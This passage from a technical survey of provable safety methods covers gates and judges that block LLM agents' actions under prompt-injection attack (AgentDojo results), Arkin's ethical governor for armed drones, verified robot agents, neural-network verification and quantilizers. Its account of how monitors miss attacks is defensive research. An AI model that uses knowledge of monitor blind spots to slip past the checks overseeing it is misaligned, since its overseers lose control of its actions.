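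With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. At 20%, it missed about 14%, but the margin of error extended above the limit. More examples would help, but longer tasks need many more. One way to certify a 5% limit for a 20-step task is to allow each step a rate of 0.25%, which takes at least 399 examples of violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps.

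A certificate for a gate that uses a fallible judge means little unless the gate's developers report how often it blocks harmless actions. The certificate also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to mislead the judge.

Knowing both error rates isn't enough to predict how well the agent will work, because a blocked agent may change its plans. Ray describes two systems whose judges have the same error rates and whose agents behave identically without a gate. After a block, one agent stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Developers must run an agent with the gate on to find out how it responds to being blocked.

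Ray tested such gates with a small language model over 949 AgentDojo runs per gate. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a different judge blocked only 12% of calls and kept completion at 24.3%, but 30 attacks succeeded, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on.

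## Robots whose decision logic is verified

A gate that inspects software commands can read exact symbols, but a robot has to produce its own symbols from camera images and distance readings. Jilk complained that designers of safe agents pass over the uncertainty in this step. The designs he had in mind included Arkin's ethical governor for military robots and the rational agents that Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues verify. Both apply logic to a description of the situation that other software has prepared.

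### Arkin's ethical governor

The governor, part of a robot architecture that Arkin set out in a 2007 technical report, sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and checks only lethal actions. Its rules are records in a database. Each record gives the type of rule (a prohibition or an obligation), its origin, a description in words, whether it is active on this mission, and a logical condition. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the condition

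```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

where "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

The governor permits an attack only if no active prohibition applies and at least one obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, does. It then searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that destroys the target with little harm to anyone else. If even the best combination would do too much damage relative to the target's military importance, the governor blocks the attack. Whenever a test fails, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission. Because it can always hold its fire, it avoids the braking robot's problem of running out of safe actions.

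Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because the rules allow limited harm for a target of that importance.

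Before any of this logic runs, the perception system has to label each target as a combatant or noncombatant and attach a measure of certainty, which the governor compares with a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor also needs data on where the cemetery is and how far each weapon's effects reach. If the drone labels a family at a graveside as soldiers and its map omits the cemetery, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit the attack. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption, though they expected machines to manage it eventually. In an interview with Weng, Arkin said that the logic "doesn't have to be deep", and that his group had developed another version of the governor for health care.

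Jilk quotes a related criticism from Miles Brundage's *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). Whether an attack is lawful may depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant, and perhaps no algorithm, whoever carries it out, can settle such questions. Brundage points out that people also make mistakes in combat, and suggests this may be because any finite agent has limited knowledge and computing power. This is a good argument against a guarantee but a weaker one against using a governor, which might still make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Only evidence from the field could show whether it does.

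### Beliefs, goals and plans

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) divide a robot's software into a control layer and an agent above it. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent chooses the destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent then intervenes only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is needed.

The agent is "rational" in the sense that it has explicit reasons for its choices. Its program contains beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, one plan applies when the agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food. Its steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten.

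Fisher and colleagues verify such agents by model checking, which is feasible because the agent rarely deals with exact sensor values. For example, it receives a signal that fuel pressure has dropped below a threshold, but not the pressure itself. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and explore the alternatives. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this method checks the code the agent will run, and that it doesn't slow the robot down because the checking is done beforehand.

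The theorems are about beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the usual safety requirement with a requirement on the agent:

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $B$ means "the agent believes that". They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but this is weaker than the formula. A household robot with its camera unplugged satisfies the paraphrase because it never believes that it is standing on the cat, but it doesn't satisfy the formula because it has no belief that the cat is safe.

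### A satellite with a broken thruster

The most detailed case study concerns an agent that must move a satellite in low Earth orbit into the middle position in a line of satellites. The satellite has three thrusters, x, y and z, each with two fuel lines. If one line bursts, the agent can switch to the other. The engineers had tested the software in simulation and on a physical test rig before they tried to verify it.

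They first listed every belief that could reach the agent from outside, by reading the code that turns sensor data into symbols. They found four kinds: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, that a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and that a plan for reaching a position is ready.

They then replaced the rest of the satellite and the space around it with a small program that gives the agent a random selection of these beliefs each time it acts. The model checker explores every possible selection. In some runs the plan never arrives, and in others a thruster breaks, recovers and breaks again.

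In such an environment, nobody can prove that the agent will ever believe it is in position, because the good news may never come. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote their assumptions into the theorem. The simplest version, in which no thruster breaks, is

$$\text{planning succeeds} \wedge \text{execution succeeds} \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\, B\,\text{maintaining(middle)}$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually". "Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a plan, it eventually believes that it has one. "Execution succeeds" means that whenever it carries out a plan, it eventually believes that it has reached the position. The checker proved this on a laptop in ten seconds after building 33 states. Allowing thrusters to break made the task much larger:

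| What may break | What the agent eventually believes | Incoming beliefs | Combinations at each step | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is holding its position | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster x | It is holding its position, if switching fuel lines always works | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any thruster | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

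Each extra yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the second result to all three thrusters, because the checker would have taken too long to build the states.

Verification also found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. The original program had no plan for learning of a broken thruster after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues report another bug, in which a message arriving during recovery from a burst fuel line could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. Such coincidences are rare in tests, but a model checker covers them all, except for news that arrives while the agent is still reasoning. Dennis and colleagues left out that case to keep the search manageable, by assuming that reasoning takes no time and that beliefs change only when the agent acts.

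### The agent inside the agent

Jilk imagines a robot with an inner component that outputs either G, meaning that it will choose a good action, or B, meaning that it will choose a bad one. He calls such a component an "agentic homunculus", an agent inside the agent. The developers write it so that it always outputs G. They can easily prove that it does, which gives the robot provably good intentions. But the rest of the program determines what the robot does, so the proof guarantees nothing about its behaviour.

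Jilk accepts that Fisher and colleagues' agent is not as empty as this, but objects that they made verification manageable by "leaving out the hard part", namely perception and movement. He thinks the approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain, but not for general AI.

Jilk's rule against killing shows the difficulty. For an agent of this kind, the rule would become "never adopt a plan that you believe will kill someone". Suppose a household robot's list of lethal methods omits unlit gas rings. If the robot turns on the gas without lighting it and leaves the kitchen, it never believes that its plan is lethal. The theorem that the robot follows the rule remains true even if the owner dies. Jilk adds that an agent may change its intentions halfway through a plan. The robot might lift a pan of hot oil to move it out of a child's reach, then put it down on the floor because the doorbell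 rings.

Fisher and colleagues had already conceded much of this. In the article that Jilk criticises, they write that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its overall effects". They separate the question of whether the agent makes the right choices given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. They answer only the first and leave the second to other methods.

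They treat the first question separately because people do the same with each other. A safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Nobody can prove this about a pilot, but engineers can prove something similar about a program. Fisher and colleagues checked an agent for unmanned aircraft against three of the British Rules of the Air, including the rule that an aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on. Such a proof also helps investigators determine responsibility after an accident. If the agent provably never chooses an option that it believes to be dangerous, they can look for a false or missing belief, or for a fault in the layers below.

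Theorems about beliefs can also lead to theorems about the world, if someone supplies the missing premises. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. They first proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
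- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays still.

From these, a theorem prover derived that the robot will find the person. This follows Jackson's pattern of deriving a requirement from a specification and a description of the environment. The third assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it because the person might crawl into a square the robot has already searched.

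This work states the missing premises that would connect logic to the world more clearly than most engineering does, so it is unfair to say that it hides the gap between them. But Jilk is right that the theorem about the agent gives no reason to believe those premises, and a small mistake in one of them can matter enormously.

Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control agent is a good example. They proved that it accelerates only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car ahead. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed $v$ with equally strong brakes, which slow them at a rate $b$. In the worst case, the follower accelerates at a rate $A$ for its whole reaction time $\varepsilon$ before it brakes, so the gap must be more than

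$$\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right)$$

At 30 metres per second, with $A = 2$, $b = 6$ and a reaction time of one second, this is about 41 metres. If a programmer forgot the term $\varepsilon v$, the car would treat anything over 1.3 metres as safe. The theorem about the agent would still hold, because the agent would accelerate only when it believed it was safe. Dennis and colleagues say they assume that other software calculates "safe" correctly. Dividing the work this way is reasonable here, because other researchers had separately proved that a suitable formula prevents collisions.

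The reply is much less convincing for a general agent. An agent that has no concept of a child cannot knowingly endanger one, and removing beliefs from an agent usually makes it easier to verify. Jilk's component that always outputs G is the extreme case. A proof's usefulness therefore depends on whether the agent can form beliefs about the relevant hazards. For the satellite, engineers could list these beliefs and test the sensors that inform them. Nobody has such a list for a household, and even 30 yes-or-no beliefs would give about a billion combinations at each step.

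The agent loses capability mainly in high-level decision-making. The control layer can use neural networks without affecting the proof, but people have to write the agent's plans in advance. Dennis and colleagues left the verification of agents that learn new plans to future work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), to which Fisher and Dennis contributed, describes the same compromise: symbolic designs are often easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. The report includes a case close to the household robot. Researchers model-checked the decision rules of Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, and offered similar checks for behaviours that users add. The report lists the variety of people involved and the changing home environment as open problems.

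### A nuclear inspection robot

The group's recent work also uses a verified agent as a gate. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear facilities. Ordinary, unverified software plans its route and drives it. A separate agent monitors the readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, and must stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Its only plan is:

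```
when the belief "too close" appears:
    send the stop signal
    add the belief "stopped"
```

This arrangement costs less capability than making a verified agent choose the route, since the engineers can use any navigation software they like. But the theorem is also narrower:

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{too close} \Rightarrow \Diamond\, B\,\text{stopped})$$

The requirement used the word "immediately", but the model checker cannot express explicit times, so the theorem guarantees only "eventually". The homunculus argument applies almost perfectly here, because the plan itself adds the belief "stopped", and the theorem would be true even if the stop signal never reached the wheels. The test environment printed in the paper also supplies only the belief "stopped". This listing is an excerpt, but if the full version does the same, the agent never believes that it is too close during the check,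 and the theorem holds trivially. The property is clearly true from the plan anyway, but a successful check of this kind can easily look more informative than it is.

A second proof covers the next component, a relay that passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues proved that the relay sends a speed of zero whenever a stop request is in force. Their proof applies to a model written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but the robot runs a Python version. The two versions seem to differ slightly. In the model, a stop request lasts until a message cancels it, but according to the paper, the robot resumes driving once no new stop signals arrive.

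Benjumea and colleagues tested the remaining links in a simulator and a laboratory. They moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They say that they have not verified the sensor processing, the communication software or the safety of the whole system, and that the robot might stop beside something hazardous. In the prototype, the navigation software and the safety agent share one lidar, so a single fault could give both wrong data. The researchers say that a final version should keep the two systems independent.

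The form of the rule also affects what happens if a sensor fails. The cruise-control agent may accelerate only if it believes it is safe, so without a reading it stays slow. The nuclear robot's agent stops the robot only if it believes the robot is too close, so without a reading the robot keeps driving. Both rules are easy to verify. The first is more cautious, but it would make a car with an unreliable sensor much slower.

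Regulators have to judge the whole robot, and a proof about one agent is only part of the evidence they need. IEEE 7009-2024 now provides a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, but certification is still uncommon. In a survey for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, and the open problem they give for the nuclear robot is showing that its autonomy is acceptably safe. They also describe a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers combined proofs, monitors and physical tests. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation exceeded the limits of the real hardware.

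## Aircraft and vehicles with learned perception

Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues proved theorems about what a robot believes, and left other methods to show that those beliefs are true. In aircraft and cars, such beliefs increasingly come from a neural network that turns camera images into statements like "the centre line is two metres to the left". Researchers have tried to include these networks in the proofs. They can now verify much larger networks than they could ten years ago, but a proof about images still needs a simpler substitute for the images the camera might capture.

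### Collision avoidance from five numbers

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried that this would take too much memory on certified flight computers, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

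In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks obey given rules. A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether any input in a given range breaks a rule. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, far too many to check one by one.

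Reluplex avoids most of them. It starts by ignoring the link between each unit's input and output and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. It then repairs the units whose output doesn't match their input. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when a unit has needed five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values that each unit can take, which often settles the unit's state without a split. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough.

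| Rule | Networks | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
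| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Broken | 11 hours |

Another rule was that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier found that 35 of 36 networks broke this rule. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction. The verifier had therefore correctly found violations of a mistaken specification.

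These rules were easy to write because the networks replaced a table that already used distances, angles and speeds measured by other equipment. A rule can therefore define "an aircraft directly ahead" as a range of distances and a range of angles. The theorems are about the networks' output signals, and they don't show that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move afterwards. The proofs themselves have a smaller gap, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

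### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Every year since 2020, verification tools have competed on a shared set of networks and rules. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the 13 tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered most of them in less than three seconds. In the main part of the competition, it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

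The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the program.

For each question, a tool tries to prove that a rule holds for every input in a given set or to find an input that breaks it. The table gives the winner's results for four kinds of network.

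| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, simplified for the competition | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some questions about VGG16, for example, let only a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, combine numbers in more complicated ways, so the people who proposed the transformer test used a shallow, narrow network. It classifies only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

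The tool ACT, which came tenth, reported that all 200 rules for the vision transformers hold. The competition accepts such an answer unless another tool finds a counterexample. It doesn't yet require a proof that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Ten of ACT's answers to other questions were counted as incorrect, and the score doesn't show whether its result here is a real advance or a bug.

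*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next token when its input changes very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples using a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 would have raised this to 54%, but sampling had exposed false certificates at that factor. Because the factor was chosen using test results, the certificates are something between a proof and a test result.

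Leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 8,000 times as many as GPT-2.

Training a network with verification in mind can make it easier to verify but less accurate. One benchmark in the competition uses networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Its proposer trained them to resist changes in every pixel of up to $2/255$ or $8/255$ of the full brightness range, where $1/255$ is the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. An image counts towards provable accuracy only if the network can be proved to classify it correctly after every allowed change.

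| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Both networks have the same architecture. Requiring resistance to larger changes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points even on unaltered photographs. This is a loss of capability, and most people would still hardly notice the larger changes.

### Which images show a runway?

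Suppose engineers want to prove that whenever a camera-steered aircraft is two metres left of the centre line, its network estimates that position to within half a metre. The conditions in the ACAS Xu rules were ranges of numbers, but the condition here covers every image the camera could record from that position, including in rain, at dusk or with tyre marks across the paint. People recognise such images easily, but nobody can write down a formula for the whole set. With such a formula, engineers would have little need for the network, because they could already use the formula to relate images to positions.

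Rueß and Burton describe how engineers use training data in place of a specification. The images represent the conditions the system will meet, and the labels represent the right answers. Such a specification is incomplete in an open environment, where some conditions are unknown in advance and others change after the system goes into use. The network may also get some of its own training images wrong.

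Most verifiers of image networks therefore prove something more modest, called local robustness. They take one image $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly and try to show that

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0)$$

or in words, that the class stays the same if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This needs no definition of a runway, because a person has already labelled $x_0$. It can expose real weaknesses. In the test with road signs, two of the three networks classify at least 95% of ordinary German signs correctly, yet for 36 of the 45 questions the winning tool found a small change that alters the answer, and no tool proved robustness for a single one.

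A proof of local robustness covers few of the images that a moving camera will record. Most images within $\varepsilon$ of a photograph are that photograph with noise added. Rolling the aircraft forward by half a metre changes many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, comes closer to physical conditions by testing camera movements. Its designers calculated the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves or turns slightly, and the tools had to prove that the network still recognises the object. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases. The movements are tiny, though, for example a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that size, covering one metre of travel along a single line would take 50,000 proofs. Those proofs would apply only to the same furniture and lighting, so a household robot would need a new set whenever somebody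 moved a chair.

### A generator in place of the camera

Research on a camera-guided taxiing system, usually called TaxiNet, found a way to state a rule for all positions at once. A neural network looks at the taxiway through a camera and steers the aircraft at a steady speed. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaced the camera with a second network, which learned to produce realistic images for any position of the aircraft. If $g$ is this generator and $C$ is the controller, the steering command is

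$$u = C(g(p, \theta, z_1, z_2))$$

where $p$ is the distance from the centre line and $\theta$ is the error in heading. The numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between −0.8 and 0.8, account for everything else that alters the image. A verifier can treat the two networks as one. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so "two metres left of the centre line" is once again a range of numbers.

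This makes it possible to prove properties of the aircraft's movement. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and headings and calculates every command that the combined network could give. It then uses equations of motion to find every position and heading that could follow, and repeats the process. If none of these sets extends beyond the edge of the runway, the aircraft stays on it. The paper's analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre, for all images that the generator can produce.

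Sasaki and colleagues (2026) call this kind of behaviour "closed-loop", because each command affects what the network will see next. Questions at VNN-COMP are "open-loop": they concern a single pass through a network. The two are related, however, and one set of questions at VNN-COMP comes from the taxiing system. To simplify a closed-loop proof, researchers had replaced the network with a linear formula in each region of positions, plus a margin for error. The tools had to check

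$$Ax + b + \ell \;\le\; C(g(x)) \;\le\; Ax + b + h$$

where $x$ stands for the four inputs and $\ell$ and $h$ are the ends of the margin. Nine tools agreed that 59 of the 60 bounds hold and one doesn't. A closed-loop proof that relied on the false bound would be invalid until somebody widened the margin.

This proof applies to the real system only if the generator covers everything important that the camera could see. For every image the camera could record at a given position, some choice of $z_1$ and $z_2$ must produce an image that leads to the same command, or to one within the range covered by the proof. Verifying the networks can't establish this, because it depends on what real runways and weather look like. The original paper measures how well the generator's images cover the plausible ones, which is useful evidence, but only for the images in the sample. Two numbers are unlikely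 to capture variations such as snow, glare, fresh paint and a parked fuel truck.

A road-vehicle benchmark has the further problem that its two networks were trained together. One generates images of a car at a chosen distance, and the other, which also learned to tell real images from generated ones, estimates that distance. A proof that they agree could therefore succeed even if both were wrong about real cars. The best tools proved agreement within the allowed margin in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

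### A table of errors in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) replaces the camera and the network in the model of the taxiing system with probabilities measured on a representative set of images, such as how often the network outputs "centre" when the aircraft is on the left. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the risk for the whole system.

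In a small invented example, an aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right. It moves one place to the right if the network outputs "left", one place to the left if the network outputs "right", and otherwise goes straight on.

| True position | Reports "left" | Reports "centre" | Reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Centre | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Right | 1% | 4% | 95% |

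An aircraft at the centre of the taxiway leaves it only after at least two wrong reports. In each cycle, there is a 4% chance that a wrong report moves the aircraft to the side. Once it is there, there is a 1% chance that another moves it off the edge. Over 100 cycles, the risk of leaving the taxiway is about 3.9%. Engineers can calculate this risk for a network of any size, because the calculation doesn't use the network's internals.

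The calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent, given the aircraft's position, but real errors often have a lasting cause, such as low sun. Suppose the table of errors shows that the network is wrong in 1% of images. If those errors are scattered at random, any three successive images have a one-in-a-million chance of all being wrong. The table could be the same if the network were instead wrong throughout one trip in a hundred, but three errors in a row would then occur on 1% of trips.

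Conformal prediction, which is also used to calibrate gates, can avoid this assumption by treating a whole trip as one example. If engineers record the largest position error on each of 99 trips, they can use the largest of these as the error bound in their proof. The next trip will exceed that bound at most 1% of the time, however the errors within a trip are related. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, have a mode based on the same idea. NNV's developers say this mode scales better to large networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

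As with gates, new cases must be statistically similar to the recorded ones, and this can fail even if the weather and the airport stay the same. For example, with a new steering program, the aircraft may drift into positions from which the camera rarely took pictures before, so the old trips are no longer a fair sample. If the recorded error is large, the aircraft must also stay further from the edge or slow down, as a robot with an inaccurate position sensor must.

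### Watching whether the model still fits

The methods above set their assumptions before the vehicle moves. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a way to check some of those assumptions while the vehicle is moving. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.) Engineers model the car as a set of differential equations together with a control program that has some freedom, such as accelerating if there is enough room before an obstacle and otherwise braking. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the car never hits the obstacle.

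A program called ModelPlex derives two tests from this model and proves them correct. The control monitor checks whether the proof covers an action, as a shield does. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the car moved as the equations predict. Suppose that, in the model, the brakes slow the car by 5 to 7 metres per second every second, depending on slopes and wind. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second should be travelling at 3 to 5 metres per second after one second. If its speed is still 8, the model is wrong, perhaps because the road is icy.

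A method called justified speculative control uses both tests to supervise a system that learns by trial and error:

```
if the last movement fits the model:
    the learner chooses among the actions that the proof covers
otherwise:
    the learner may choose any action
```

The restrictions are removed when something goes wrong because the safety proof holds only in the world that the model describes. On ice, for example, an approved action may be worse than an unapproved one. A refined version rewards the learner for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. In experiments, this tended to bring the system back quickly to conditions that the model covers.

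As long as the model's equations are accurate, the theorem guarantees that the car never enters an unsafe state, during learning or afterwards. When they are inaccurate, the guarantee holds only if the engineers have a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. The engineers can instead program a fixed emergency action, such as braking, but they would need to show separately that it is safe on ice.

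Allowing for more variation in advance extends the guarantee to more situations but reduces performance somewhat. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with exact brakes needs more than 23 metres of free road to speed up by 2 metres per second over one second and then brake to a stop. With the variation of 1 in the example, which can affect both speeding up and braking, it needs more than 28 metres.

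The model monitor also has two limitations. It detects a mismatch only after the car has moved, which may be too late if the ice begins where the car has to brake. And because it compares sensor readings with predictions, it can miss consistent errors. If the camera never detects a grey lorry against a grey sky, each reading agrees with the last, the car moves as the equations predict, and both monitors approve every action until the car hits the lorry.

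Hunt, Fulton and colleagues later extended the approach to visual input in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. The learner uses the whole image, while a separate detector finds the objects that matter for safety and passes their positions to the control monitor. In the test problems, the learner avoided all unsafe behaviour and still earned competitive rewards. The guarantee requires only the detector to be accurate. That accuracy is still unproved, but the unproved step is now smaller and easier to test.

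### The price of staying safe under every plausible model

If engineers don't know which model is right, they can write several. Fulton and Platzer describe a method that starts with a finite set of models and discards each one that the observations contradict. The car takes only actions that the control monitors of all the remaining models allow. If the original set included the true model and some action satisfies every monitor, the car takes only actions proven safe under the true model.

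Saligrama (2026) proves in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* that the restrictions sometimes can't be lifted even as data accumulate. In his example, a machine receives a reward of $u$ for a command $u$ between 0 and $U$. Each command uses up $\theta u^2$ of a limited heat reserve $d_0$ if the machine is worn, and none if it is healthy. A sensor measures $\theta u$, which is zero for the healthy machine, plus random noise. Larger commands reveal more about the machine's condition but use up more of the reserve if the machine is worn.

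Suppose $U$, $\theta$, $d_0$ and the standard deviation of the noise are all 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. A healthy machine at full power earns 10,000. A controller that keeps to the worn machine's limit can earn at most 100, by sending the command 0.01 every time. Before exceeding that limit, a controller can collect evidence amounting to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.5 between the two hypotheses. It would need about 18 to exceed the limit regularly with a one in 100 million risk of ruining a worn machine. Saligrama's bound then implies that, on a healthy machine, the controller can exceed the limit in fewer than 4% of runs, so it earns less than 5% of what the machine could safely produce. Running for longer doesn't help, because the available evidence stays the same while the forgone reward keeps growing.

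The theorem depends only on how likely each observation is under each model, so it covers uncertainty about the sensors as well as the machinery. It applies when the informative experiment is dangerous. Saligrama also gives conditions under which a controller can learn safely with little loss, chiefly that it can repeat a safe and informative test any number of times. A car with unknown brakes meets these conditions, because braking as hard as possible is both safe and the best way to measure the brakes. But the car cannot safely test whether its camera detects children at dusk by driving towards a child at normal speed.

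## Agents whose optimisation or agency is limited by design

Shields and monitors limit what a machine may do to reach a goal, but they don't change the goal or how hard the machine pursues it. Other researchers have tried to limit these directly. A quantilizer is designed to settle for actions short of the best it can find. BoMAI is an agent that operates in a sealed room and maximises only rewards that nothing outside the room can affect. Scientist AI is intended to predict and explain without having any goals.

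### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

An agent that maximises a score will pick a terrible action if the score leaves out what makes the action terrible. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a program that trades shares to make money and ignores whether it crashes the market.

Taylor's alternative, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, a way of choosing actions at random that people already trust. For a household robot, $\gamma$ could be the mix of plans that human cleaners follow. A quantilizer ranks these plans by utility and draws one at random from the best fraction $q$. Within that fraction, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) puts it formally, each option's probability is proportional to its probability under the base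 distribution. Ignoring ties at the boundary, the quantilizer chooses plan $a$ with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No plan is ever more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. For any cost $c(a) \ge 0$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

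The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure. This is a major advantage over a gate, which can enforce only rules that somebody has written down.

Suppose that plans drawn from the base distribution have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one in a million of them causes serious harm.

| $q$ | Mean utility | Highest possible chance of harm |
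|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base distribution) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999995 | Certain |

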